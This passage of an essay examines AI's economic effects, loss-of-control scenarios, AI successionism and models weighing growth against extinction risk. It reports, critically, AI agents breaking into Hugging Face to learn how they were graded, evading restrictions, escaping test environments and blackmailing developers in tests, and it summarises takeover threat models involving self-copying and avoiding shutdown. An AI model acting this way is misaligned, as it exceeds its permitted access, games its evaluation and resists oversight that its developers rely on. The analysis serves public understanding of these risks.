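Slower progress in AI would postpone these problems but might not prevent them. As long as wages keep rising, a robot that is too expensive today will eventually become worth buying. If a robot costs ten times as much as a worker today, its price stays the same, and wages rise by 2% a year, wages would take about 116 years to catch up.

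### The comparison with horses

The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the early 1980s that machines might replace human workers as they had replaced horses. For thousands of years, inventions such as better ploughs and carriages had made horses more useful. Then tractors and lorries took over nearly everything horses did. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

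The comparison shows why comparative advantage, the principle that everyone can gain by specialising in what they are relatively good at, doesn't guarantee a living. A horse in 1950 still had a comparative advantage in some kind of work, but that work was often worth less than the horse's feed.

Trammell and Korinek note, however, that total spending on horses has gone up and down since then without approaching zero, because people enjoy riding and racing. People may likewise keep paying for human nurses, athletes and priests even if machines can do the same things. Korinek also expects people to remain useful in deciding what values AI should serve.

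More importantly, horses owned nothing, so when tractors made farms more productive, the farmers collected the gains. People own houses, shares and pension funds, and many can vote for a government that taxes the owners of machines. If the economy and share values both grew by 15% a year, $10,000 of shares would be worth about $160,000 after twenty years.

That is little help to people who own no shares, and Jones notes that labour has historically been many people's main asset. A garment worker in Bangladesh also can't vote to tax a data centre in Texas, even if the AI it runs has taken her job. The comparison with horses is therefore weakest for a homeowner with a pension in a rich democracy and strongest for a poor person in a country that owns little of the AI industry.

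### Whether the winners would still pay

The gains from AI would probably be more than enough to compensate workers. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than without AI, while labour's share falls from 60% to 45%. As a percentage of what GDP would have been without AI, labour's total income falls from 60% to about 59%, and capital owners' income rises from 40% to about 73%. Less than 2% of capital owners' gain would cover labour's total loss. Compensating every group that loses would cost more, because wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, while wages in other occupations end up 34% higher.

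The gains easily pass the Kaldor–Hicks test, meaning the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but whether they would do so depends on politics. In the past, workers had power because employers needed them to run factories and governments needed them to fight wars. Employers had to take strikes seriously, and governments built welfare states partly because they feared revolution.

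In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho fears that AI and robots would end this dependence. Elites would then have little reason to support a basic income and might stop paying for public schools. He also worries that people who can't compete with AI would invest less in learning, which would make them easier to replace. He presents this catastrophe as unlikely and thinks competition policy and political reforms could help prevent it.

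Ownership of AI could become very concentrated if advanced systems keep requiring huge investments and secret knowledge. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, would then control much of the world's cognitive work and could pressure countries by cutting off their access. Those companies would have much less power if rivals could copy the best systems cheaply.

Competition alone would not spread the gains to everyone. Nordhaus found that innovators kept only about 2% of the gains from their inventions, but his figure leaves out ordinary returns on investment. Under full automation, nearly all income could be ordinary returns on machines and land, and people who owned neither would receive very little of it, even if no company had a monopoly.

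Compensation could survive. Jones points out that rich countries already redistribute a lot, and that a much larger economy would have much more to share. Pensioners can't threaten to strike, yet democracies support them, partly because they vote and partly because other people care about them. But pensioners depend on a working population that expects to grow old too, and on governments that need those workers' taxes. If most revenue came from a handful of AI companies, a government would have good reason to listen to those companies first.

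A promise to compensate workers later is weakest if they had to enforce it after losing their economic power. They would be safer if, while employers still needed them, they received shares in AI companies or in a public fund that owned part of the industry. Even then, someone would need the power to make the companies pay.

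## How loss of control would break the process that produces the gains

Making AI companies pay would require courts, tax offices and governments that can still enforce their decisions. Societies use the same institutions to fix the problems when a technology turns out badly. If people lost control of AI, those fixes would stop working.

### How societies correct a bad technology

Suppose a company sells an AI system that runs warehouses, and the robots it directs keep injuring workers. Nobody needs to have foreseen the injuries, because people can respond in several ways after they happen:

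1. Customers cancel their contracts and go back to their old system or buy another.
2. Shareholders, who are losing money, sell their shares or replace the managers.
3. Courts award damages to the injured workers.
4. Regulators ban the system until the company fixes it.
5. A rival brings out a safer system and takes over the market.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe how this worked with self-driving cars. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Cruise put its cars on the road aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Waymo was more cautious and became the leader. Four or five companies are too few to establish a general rule, but losing a licence clearly hurts a taxi business.

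Markets often need help from governments. Narayanan and Kapoor list steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation as industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety. Customers and workers could not easily judge the danger, and they bore much of the cost of accidents. Regulators stopped this by making the companies bear that cost. Regulating social media has gone worse, partly because it is harder to show that a company's algorithm caused a particular harm than to establish the cause when a car hits a pedestrian.

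Every correction therefore depends on people who can trace the harm to its source and still have something the company needs or fears, such as money, votes or a police force. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge one possible exception, which is that a company might be so powerful that its carelessness destroyed civilisation. The company's own bankruptcy would then do little to make up for the harm. They want to prevent any company from becoming that powerful. An AI system that people could not control would be a harder case, because it could block all five corrections at once.

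### A system that resists correction

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), set out the argument that this could happen suddenly. Two of them work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence. The argument runs roughly as follows:

- Developers don't know how to give an AI system exactly the goals they want, so a superintelligence may end up with different ones.
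- Most goals are easier to achieve with more computers, energy and money, and a system can't achieve its goals after someone switches it off. It would therefore have a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, even if it felt no hostility towards anyone.
- It would plan better than the people overseeing it, so they would probably fail to stop it. It might copy itself to computers its developers don't control, blackmail or persuade employees, or become so important to power grids and armies that nobody dares switch it off.
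- After that, nobody could change its goals, and it would eventually take land and energy that people need to live.

Such a system would be a winner nobody could displace. People's claims on output would also be worth little. A pensioner might own shares in the company that built the system, but those shares are valuable only while a court can force somebody to pay her. The economy could keep growing fast without any of the output going to people.

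According to Amadori and colleagues, many heads of AI companies agree that people could not control a misaligned superintelligence, but are more hopeful that researchers will solve the alignment problem first. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether training will produce dangerous goals, and whether developers will notice in time. Amadori and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic and Palisade Research, a safety research group, in which AI systems hacked or blackmailed their developers to preserve themselves, though they were not capable enough to really succeed. The tests show that systems trained with current methods can behave this way. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would happen outside situations that researchers designed to provoke it.

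### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose control without any AI system resisting them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people fairly well because they depend on people, which is a broader version of Carvalho's argument about elites. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and wages are about 60%. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for money, and she has the money because somebody pays for her work too. People also steer the economy deliberately, through strikes, boycotts and votes. But Kulveit and colleagues think that the dependence on human work matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

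Even a dictator relies on officials, and on police officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments funded by oil need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar of governments funded by taxes on AI companies, except that AI could also do the policing. Norway is a partial counterexample because it has a lot of oil and a healthy democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens to work.

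In a society that no longer needed people, the usual ways people correct problems would weaken. Companies would lose little if customers with very little income went elsewhere, and strikes would not stop production. Judges and regulators might need AI to interpret laws that AI had drafted.

Competition would continue in this scenario, but it would make matters worse by pushing people out. A company whose managers check every important AI decision is slower than one that lets the AI decide, so it loses customers to the faster company. Creative destruction would still replace winners, but each new winner would need people less than the one before.

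Governments could try to prevent this by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. That would keep people out of poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also make citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them. The companies could also use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that the state, the economy and culture would keep one another in check.

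"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people grow richer while AI systems make more and more of the important decisions. In "absolute disempowerment", people can't get enough food, energy or land, even though the economy is booming. People in the first situation would have no reliable way to prevent the second, because they would depend on the goodwill of institutions that could do without them. An economist who looked only at household incomes would miss this danger and call the first outcome a success.

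*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose their power. This is a fair objection to the more extreme versions, because chip factories and power grids need a stable society, and mass poverty might cause enough unrest to halt AI development. It is less convincing against relative disempowerment, in which most people are comfortable and have little reason to revolt.

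The idea of a gradual loss of control is hard to test so far, because AI's effects on employment were still small in September 2026. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. There was more news that year about AI systems doing things their developers had forbidden.

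### The incidents of 2026

In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) gained access to the internet during a test. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) also describes OpenAI agents that exchanged messages through an old wiki despite restrictions, and others that attacked a public software repository. Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own.

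*Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (Acemoglu, 2026) quotes a log in which an agent noted that breaking into an outside system was beyond the scope of its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anthropic blamed its own breaches on "recklessness", meaning its agents were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

In August, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training after an unreleased model got out of its test environment, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds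 of an order to halt.

In both cases people noticed the problem and stopped the work, so they were still in control. Less reassuringly, the September pause began about a month after OpenAI had promised better monitoring and security in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

The companies' own statements are cautious. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) recommends requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. Ideally, this documentation would be a "safety case", the kind of thorough, evidence-based argument that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and admits that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aviation or nuclear power. Anthropic delayed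 its next large training run in November to work on security and alignment.

These incidents support one part of the argument that control could be lost suddenly. Capable agents broke rules to achieve a goal, and at least some recorded that they were doing so. The other parts have much less support. The agents were pursuing a better test score, and there is no sign that they had lasting plans of their own or could have kept running against OpenAI's wishes. But people can learn only about misbehaviour that leaves traces, so the known cases may make AI agents look worse at hiding than they are.

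### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI is above 10% within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. He considered the models of the time low-risk. Amadori and colleagues reproduce earlier estimates from a list on Wikipedia:

| Expert | Chance of catastrophe from AI |
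| --- | --- |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers on the subject | over 95% |
| Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft a Californian AI safety bill | 80% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate in physics | 50% |
| Paul Christiano, co-inventor of a standard method of training chatbots | 50% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25%, including deliberate misuse |
| Yann LeCun, winner of the Turing Award | 0% |

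People get onto such a list by making public statements about the risk, so it can't show what a typical expert thinks. A survey is better for that. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. Their median estimate for the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. These answers are now three years old, and AI has since progressed much faster than most people expected.

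Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone should base policy on such probability estimates. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Nobody has comparable data or rules for AI, so the estimates are personal judgements. Hendrycks's estimate, for example, rose from 20% in 2021 to 80% two years later.

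The academic literature has similar weaknesses. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Few of the papers discussed the infrastructure, institutions and companies that any dangerous AI would depend on. This is a good criticism of AI takeover stories that leave out who would run the power stations. But Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, so their review can't cover the incidents of 2026.

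The risk estimates are too uncertain to use the way an insurer uses accident rates, but they show that serious concern is common among people who know the technology well. Anyone who defends superintelligence by treating the risk as zero needs to justify that assumption, because many AI researchers reject it.

### Whether AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, though they aimed to describe the most likely future and did not claim certainty. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central power station and a clear rise in productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers before electric motors helped much.

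Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible seizes all the world's resources to do it. They reply that companies don't hand over such power to untested systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly stole them, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. More advanced systems would likewise have to prove reliable before anybody let them make important decisions. Companies could audit and monitor them, restrict their access, and install automatic cut-offs. More and more jobs would consist of supervising AI. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

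They regard catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more observations ruled that out. But the astronomers took the 2% seriously and kept watching. With superintelligence, we might not find out whether the risk was real until the catastrophe happened.

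Supervision might not work if AI became much more capable than its supervisors. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will gain such a lead, because people can use AI too, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) offers chess as a counterexample. Teams of a person and a computer used to beat computers playing alone, but since about 2013 the person has added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but attribute it to the computer's speed, which they think matters in few other tasks. The post replies that protein structures don't have to be predicted quickly, yet AI raised the accuracy of predictions from about 40% to about 90%. The AI Futures Project also argues that control would not be enough if the systems were misaligned.

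If AI is a normal technology, adoption should be slow, misbehaviour should come to light while it is still minor, and companies should respond to it. The evidence from 2026 fits the first prediction reasonably well. Even a critic discussed in a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay grants that the economy looks as it would if AI were a normal technology, although he is much more pessimistic about cyberattacks and biological risks.

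However, slow adoption does not protect against an AI system that escapes before anyone has adopted it. The Hugging Face agents, for example, were still in testing. Kapoor and Narayanan now accept that they paid too little attention to development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking. The second admission matters because their original argument relied on companies having good business reasons to control their systems.

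Kapoor and Narayanan maintain that the incidents support their main claim about gradual change. The agents' behaviour became public while they were far from able to do serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce. Known security methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with AI's abilities if companies invest enough in control, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

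This is a reasonable reading of 2026, but it depends on having enough time between warnings. If AI is already speeding up AI research, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests, companies will have less time to learn from each failure before they build something more capable.

The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the premise altogether. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have no idea how to build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026), he dismisses the hope that AI will work it out by improving itself as an old idea of Silicon Valley futurists. METR's estimate counts against him here too, though faster research doesn't guarantee superintelligence.

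### Distorted intelligence

Acemoglu thinks the incidents result from how AI companies train their models, not from approaching superintelligence. Companies use reinforcement learning to raise scores on narrow measures, such as user approval or the number of tasks completed, and the models learn to cheat, flatter and sound overconfident. Companies also keep retraining the same large model for coding, law, mathematics and other fields, and he suspects that each round distorts its behaviour elsewhere in ways nobody can foresee. He calls the result "distorted intelligence" and compares the models to cars with impressive engines but faulty steering and brakes. He recommends using simpler measures that are harder to game and confining models to well-defined areas such as legal work. He sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control.

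If he is right, better measures and narrower uses should make such incidents rarer, and models trained in the present way should become less reliable as people demand more of them. The incidents fit his diagnosis, since agents that break into another company to improve a test score are pursuing a narrow measure to an absurd degree. But his description of these models as a "brittle house of cards" fits badly, because the models were becoming more capable while they misbehaved. In the weeks around the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks.

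The economist Joshua Gans made a similar point in October, in a Twitter exchange he later collected as *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). He replied to Acemoglu that such systems are "super AND distorted", and that this is what AI safety researchers have always worried about. The paperclip maximiser, for example, is a very capable system with a badly chosen target. Gans is right. Acemoglu has given a plausible account of how misalignment arises, and a system with distorted goals would become more dangerous as it became more capable. Acemoglu's reassurance also applies only to "better trained" models, and companies have yet to show that they can train models well enough.

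Gans disagrees with Acemoglu's remedy too. He fears that confining AI to safe areas would stop most people from experimenting with it and leave discovery to a few. He thinks the public might never have heard of today's AI under such rules. He would rather deal with harms after they occur, and he is optimistic because people have learned to live with other people, "with all their distortions".

Gans's argument is persuasive for an AI that flatters its users or invents legal precedents, and Acemoglu's restrictions could cost more than they save there. But people manage one another's faults by dismissing, suing and imprisoning those who do serious harm, which works because no single person can outwit everyone else or make thousands of copies of himself. Gans's approach can therefore protect people only from AI systems that they can still switch off.

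## Whether the replacement of humans could count as progress

Some writers accept that people might lose control of AI, or even die out, and think the result could still be progress. They see this as creative destruction, in which AI would replace humanity the way new firms replace old ones.

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI startup Mechanize, made a careful version of this argument in *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* (Barnett, 2026). He posted it on 29 March on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can. Those who want to pause AI often say that they support technology in general and make one exception, because AI could kill everybody. Barnett replies roughly as follows:

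1. Major technologies have always destroyed what some people thought of as the world. Farming brought wars, slavery and migrations that wiped out whole hunter-gatherer cultures.
2. The world went on anyway, because it was larger than any tribe.
3. The world is also larger than the human species. AI systems will be a new class of thinking beings, and most of the friendships, discoveries and joys of the future will probably be theirs.
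4. Human extinction would therefore not be the end of everything valuable, and AI threatens "the world" much as earlier technologies did.

Barnett predicts that people and AI will live together peacefully, and says it would be a terrible tragedy if AI turned violent. But he is happy to give up the world he knows for material progress, just as he is glad his ancestors gave up theirs.

### People who want a successor

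Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes "AI successionists", who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir. They think it is wrong to align AI with human values, and they would hand over the world even if people went extinct. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised an invitation-only symposium about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. According to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. Many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace people.

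*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public debates about AI risk, found four speakers who argued that AI could carry life from Earth into space. In some versions of the argument, this could happen even if humans on Earth died out.

Torres points out in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by AI and want instead to become posthuman, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres objects to both plans, but the difference matters for the economic argument because people who successfully became posthuman, unlike people replaced by AI, would be around to enjoy the gains.

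Some people expect humans to hand over control to AI but don't want this to happen. Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that an employee of a large AI company said he would prefer a different outcome to rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, but could see no other once superintelligence existed.

Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), offers a psychological explanation for the spread of these ideas. He argues that it is painful to believe AI is both exciting and deadly, and that seeing the replacement of humanity as heroic or inevitable relieves the pain. He adds in the comments that almost no philosophers endorse such views. A critic replied that this kind of explanation can be used against anyone, since people may also believe in AI risk because they enjoy having a secret insight. The critic is right that the appeal of a belief doesn't show it to be false, so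 Barnett's argument needs an answer on its merits.

### What the hunter-gatherers lost

Barnett's first step conflates losing a way of life with being killed. A hunter who takes up farming loses her way of life but may live to see her grandchildren, whereas a hunter whom farmers kill loses everything. It is reasonable to accept the loss of a way of life in return for progress, as many emigrants do, but that doesn't make it reasonable to accept being killed.

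When readers criticised an earlier draft, Barnett granted that there was a credible though small risk of human extinction, which would be very bad, but repeated that it would not destroy all value. One reader had objected that people who took up farming expected that they and their children would eat the bread, and would probably have refused to farm if they had foreseen being invaded and replaced. Another wrote that most hunter-gatherers never chose farming, but went on hunting until farmers outnumbered them and then killed them or took over their land.

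Barnett conceded that his ancestors understood their situation less well than people understand AI today, and asked whether the trade was a bad one in hindsight. He is probably right that most people would say it was not. But the people looking back are the heirs of those who gained. The displaced hunter-gatherers gained nothing, although some of them had children with farmers, and many people alive today descend from both. If AI replaced everybody, there would be no human descendants to enjoy the results. AI systems might be glad it had happened, but that is a different kind of benefit and needs its own defence.

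Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, uses the same history as a warning. She asks readers to imagine hunter-gatherers suddenly living in crowded settlements, with epidemics and organised armies. Whether farming looks like a good precedent depends heavily on whether readers picture themselves as the hunter-gatherers or as people living thousands of years later.

### Pausing electricity in 1880

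Barnett also argues that the exception for AI will become less credible as AI grows. In simple growth models, AI that can do people's work would make the economy grow at least ten times as fast. AI would then drive nearly all innovation, so stopping it would be like stopping technology. He compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most of the technologies that later depended on electricity.

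If the growth models are right, a pause could be very expensive. Suppose AI would raise annual growth from 2% to 15%, and a two-year pause would keep it at 2%. At the end of the pause, the economy would be about 21% smaller than it would have been without one. If AI would raise growth only to 3%, the economy would be about 2% smaller.

The date 1880 is awkward for Barnett's argument because it came about four decades before electricity clearly raised productivity. People would have lost very little at the time from a two-year pause in 1880, and the later benefits would have arrived about two years late. This suggests that a pause does the least harm before an economy has come to depend on a technology.

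A pause on training more capable models would also leave existing AI in use, just as a ban on larger generators would let people keep their lamps. One commenter expected growth of more than 5% a year even if AI became no more intelligent after 2027, because companies would still be adapting it to robots and other uses. Barnett was very sceptical, pointing out that most proposals for a pause would limit the supply of AI chips, which companies also need for training robots. The amount of growth during a pause would therefore depend on the kind of pause.

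The comparison shows only what we would lose by pausing. Pausing electricity would not have made human extinction less likely, whereas people who want to pause AI think that pausing it would. Barnett doubts that a pause would help much, but that is a separate argument. He also wrote in a March 2026 comment on *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) that the usefulness of AI agents "is precisely what makes them risky". If so, the dangers of AI will grow along with its share of the economy, and the exception need not become less credible.

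### Whose welfare counts

Economists don't mind when a firm disappears, because a firm has no welfare of its own. They care about the people who own it, work for it or buy from it, and those people are still there after it closes. If AI replaced humanity, the household that stands for everybody in the Academy's model would be gone. An economist could still call the result a gain by counting AI systems as part of the household, but the model provides no basis for deciding whether to do so.

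The same choice comes up in any measure of total welfare. The simplest one is

W = the sum of u_i over every i in S

where u_i measures how well life goes for being i, and S is the set of beings who count. A market can change every u_i, but somebody has to choose S before adding anything up. Economic historians who praise the tractor count the cheaper food it brought to people, and leave out the millions of horses whose numbers it reduced. Perhaps they should have counted the horses. No fact about prices or output could settle that.

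Suppose 80 billion AI systems replace 8 billion people, and each person has a welfare of 1. Totals are in billions.

| Who counts, and how | Welfare of each AI system | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People only, total | any | 8 | 0 |
| People and AI, total | 0.5 | 8 | 40 |
| People and AI, total | 0 (no experiences) | 8 | 0 |
| People and AI, total | −0.1 (lives slightly worse than nothing) | 8 | −8 |
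| People and AI, average | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Replacement counts as a gain in only one row of the table. It would also be a loss on a person-affecting view, which holds that outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, in this case those alive now. On that view, replacement would be a loss however good the AI systems' lives were.

Replacement wins in the row for total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett argues that some plausible versions of this theory recommend speeding up AI, because AI populations could become enormous while human ones are hardly growing. He calls this "population accelerationism". But the theory may favour creating AI minds without favouring the end of human ones. Even total utilitarians should prefer 80 billion AI systems together with 8 billion people,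 which gives a total of 48, to the AI systems alone, unless the people use up resources that would support more welfare elsewhere.

The usual economic tests are little help here. The Kaldor–Hicks test can't justify replacement, because nobody can compensate the dead. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh said economists had neglected human extinction because their tools suit small changes and risks that markets can price.

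### Whether AI systems would have good lives

Barnett's third step holds only if AI systems have welfare. He expects them to be conscious because he accepts physicalism, the view that minds are entirely physical. But physicalists disagree about which physical systems are conscious. A computer could be conscious if consciousness depends on how a system processes information, but if it depends on something about living cells, a computer might behave exactly like a happy person and feel nothing.

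Bostrom describes a civilisation with marvellous technology and nobody to enjoy it as "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this worry is confused because it assumes without justification that biology has a special quality that computers can't reproduce. But he bears more of the burden of proof than he allows. A serious chance that AI can't be conscious would be reason enough to hesitate before giving up minds that everybody knows to be conscious, so someone who wants to avoid replacement doesn't have to prove that it can't.

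The same uncertainty is also a reason not to treat AI systems as mere tools. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) considers machine consciousness hypothetical, but notes that if it were real, unplugging an AI might be killing it, and putting it to work might be forced labour. People could take these possibilities seriously and still object to being replaced.

Consciousness would not by itself make AIs' lives good. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) asks whether it is better for an AI to exist briefly as a slave and then be switched off than never to exist. Anyone unsure of the answer can't assume that having more AI minds is an improvement.

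The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom one of Barnett's commenters quotes, makes a further distinction between whether an AI can suffer or enjoy itself and whether it wants things that people regard as good. An AI may have either property without the other. A paperclip maximiser, for example, might feel deep satisfaction while turning every forest into paperclips. Christiano thinks an AI's preferences matter most for the long-run future, because they determine what it does with the world. A misaligned superintelligence would have no particular reason to fill its computers with happy minds if it could use the computers for something else.

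Barnett answers that people set a low moral standard, since they run factory farms, and that AI systems that learn from human writing will probably share many human moral concepts. Both points are fair, but a system can understand a moral concept without caring about it. For example, at least some of the agents that broke rules in 2026 recorded that they were going beyond their task.

*A case against successionism for Galaxy-brain Gavin* tries to persuade readers who have no preference for their own species. It imagines replacing all ants with a new kind that is as clever as a pigeon but has no instinct to dig nests or look after its young. The new ants would soon die out, leaving no ants at all. Similarly, an AI might be able to destroy humanity but lack some trait that a civilisation needs to last. The analogy is imperfect, because a superintelligence could study people before replacing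 them, while a pigeon can't study what ants do. But destroying a civilisation is much easier than running one, so an AI that was brilliant at designing viruses and mediocre at maintaining power stations could wipe out humanity and then fail to survive itself.

### Favouring one's own survival

Even if the AI systems were conscious, happy and kind, people could object to being replaced by them without being mistaken. They could favor humanity without believing that humans are worth more, just as a man can pull his own daughter out of a river before a stranger's child without believing that she is worth more. Replacement would also end people's plans and attachments, and somebody else's happiness doesn't make up for that.

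Barnett disagreed in April 2024, writing that putting "human values" above "AI values" is "largely arbitrary and baseless, from an impartial moral perspective". He respects the autonomy of many people whose values he dislikes, and he would let AI systems have some control of the future, as he would human children. However, children don't normally take over by killing their parents, and the generations live side by side for decades.

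"Human values" can also mean either the interests of humans or what people believe to be good. Barnett is right that impartial morality gives human interests no automatic priority. But anyone with moral beliefs has to prefer them to opposite ones. A person who thinks torture is wrong can object to a future full of torture whether the victims are human or digital, even if she won't be alive to see it.

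In the same post, Barnett says that morality is arbitrary, that it "can be anything we want it to be", and that he chooses to give substantial weight to people who exist now. This weakens his objection considerably, because if all moral starting points are arbitrary, loyalty to humanity is no more baseless than impartiality. His own choice is also partly a form of loyalty.

When a critic asked who had given AI companies the right to risk eight billion lives, Barnett answered that he judges actions by their consequences and sees little difference between causing harm and allowing it. This answers only part of the objection, because consent matters in economics too. One reason to think a sale benefits both sides is that either could have refused. Creative destruction often hurts people who never agreed to it, such as the weavers, so a lack of consent isn't enough to rule out a technology. But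 Parliament could have compensated the weavers, whereas nobody could compensate the people whom AI had replaced.

Barnett argues for speeding up AI mainly on the basis of the benefits he expects for people alive now, so he doesn't need the argument about successors. Those people would receive none of the benefits if AI replaced them.

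## Weighing faster growth against the risk of extinction

The benefits that Barnett expects from AI might justify some risk of extinction, and economists have tried to calculate how much. Jones (2023) used two simple models to do this in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in an economics journal in 2024.

### When to switch the AI off

In the first model, society can run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year. Each year it runs, there is a 1% chance that it kills everyone. Society chooses how many years to run the AI, then switches it off and keeps the standard of living reached by then. Jones made up the 1% for illustration. He chose 10%, five times America's usual growth rate, to be generous about AI's benefits.

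Economists compare extra consumption with a risk of death by using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people give up to avoid a small risk of death, divided by the size of that risk. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, they pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. American agencies use values of around $10 million. A typical 40-year-old has about 40 years left, so each year is worth about $250,000. Jones puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in a year.

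One more year of AI would raise the average American's consumption by 10%, or $4,000, in every later year. Each of those years is worth $240,000 to her, so a 1% chance of losing them to extinction is an expected loss of $2,400 a year. That is less than the gain, so the AI is worth running. If the risk were 2%, the expected loss would be $4,800 a year, which exceeds the gain, and society should never switch the AI on.

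The general rule follows from the same comparison. Let c be consumption, u(c) the wellbeing it brings, and u′(c) the extra wellbeing from one more unit. Call the growth rate g and the yearly risk δ. Another year of AI adds g × c × u′(c) to wellbeing and costs δ × u(c) on average, so society should stop when the two are equal:

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the right side is 10, so society should run the AI until the value of a year of life rises from six years' consumption to ten, and then stop. The value rises as people get richer because an extra dollar means less to them and they will give up more dollars to stay alive.

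### How fast money loses its value

How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on how quickly marginal utility diminishes, or how much less each extra unit of consumption adds to wellbeing than the one before. Economists describe this with a parameter, γ. If γ = 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the previous one.

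With log utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when ln c = 4, so consumption has to grow about 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years at a 1% yearly risk is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so society accepts a one in three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today's, which takes four and a half years and carries an extinction risk of about 4%.

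| γ | Consumption at the end, as a multiple of today's | Years of running AI | Total risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 8 | 8% |
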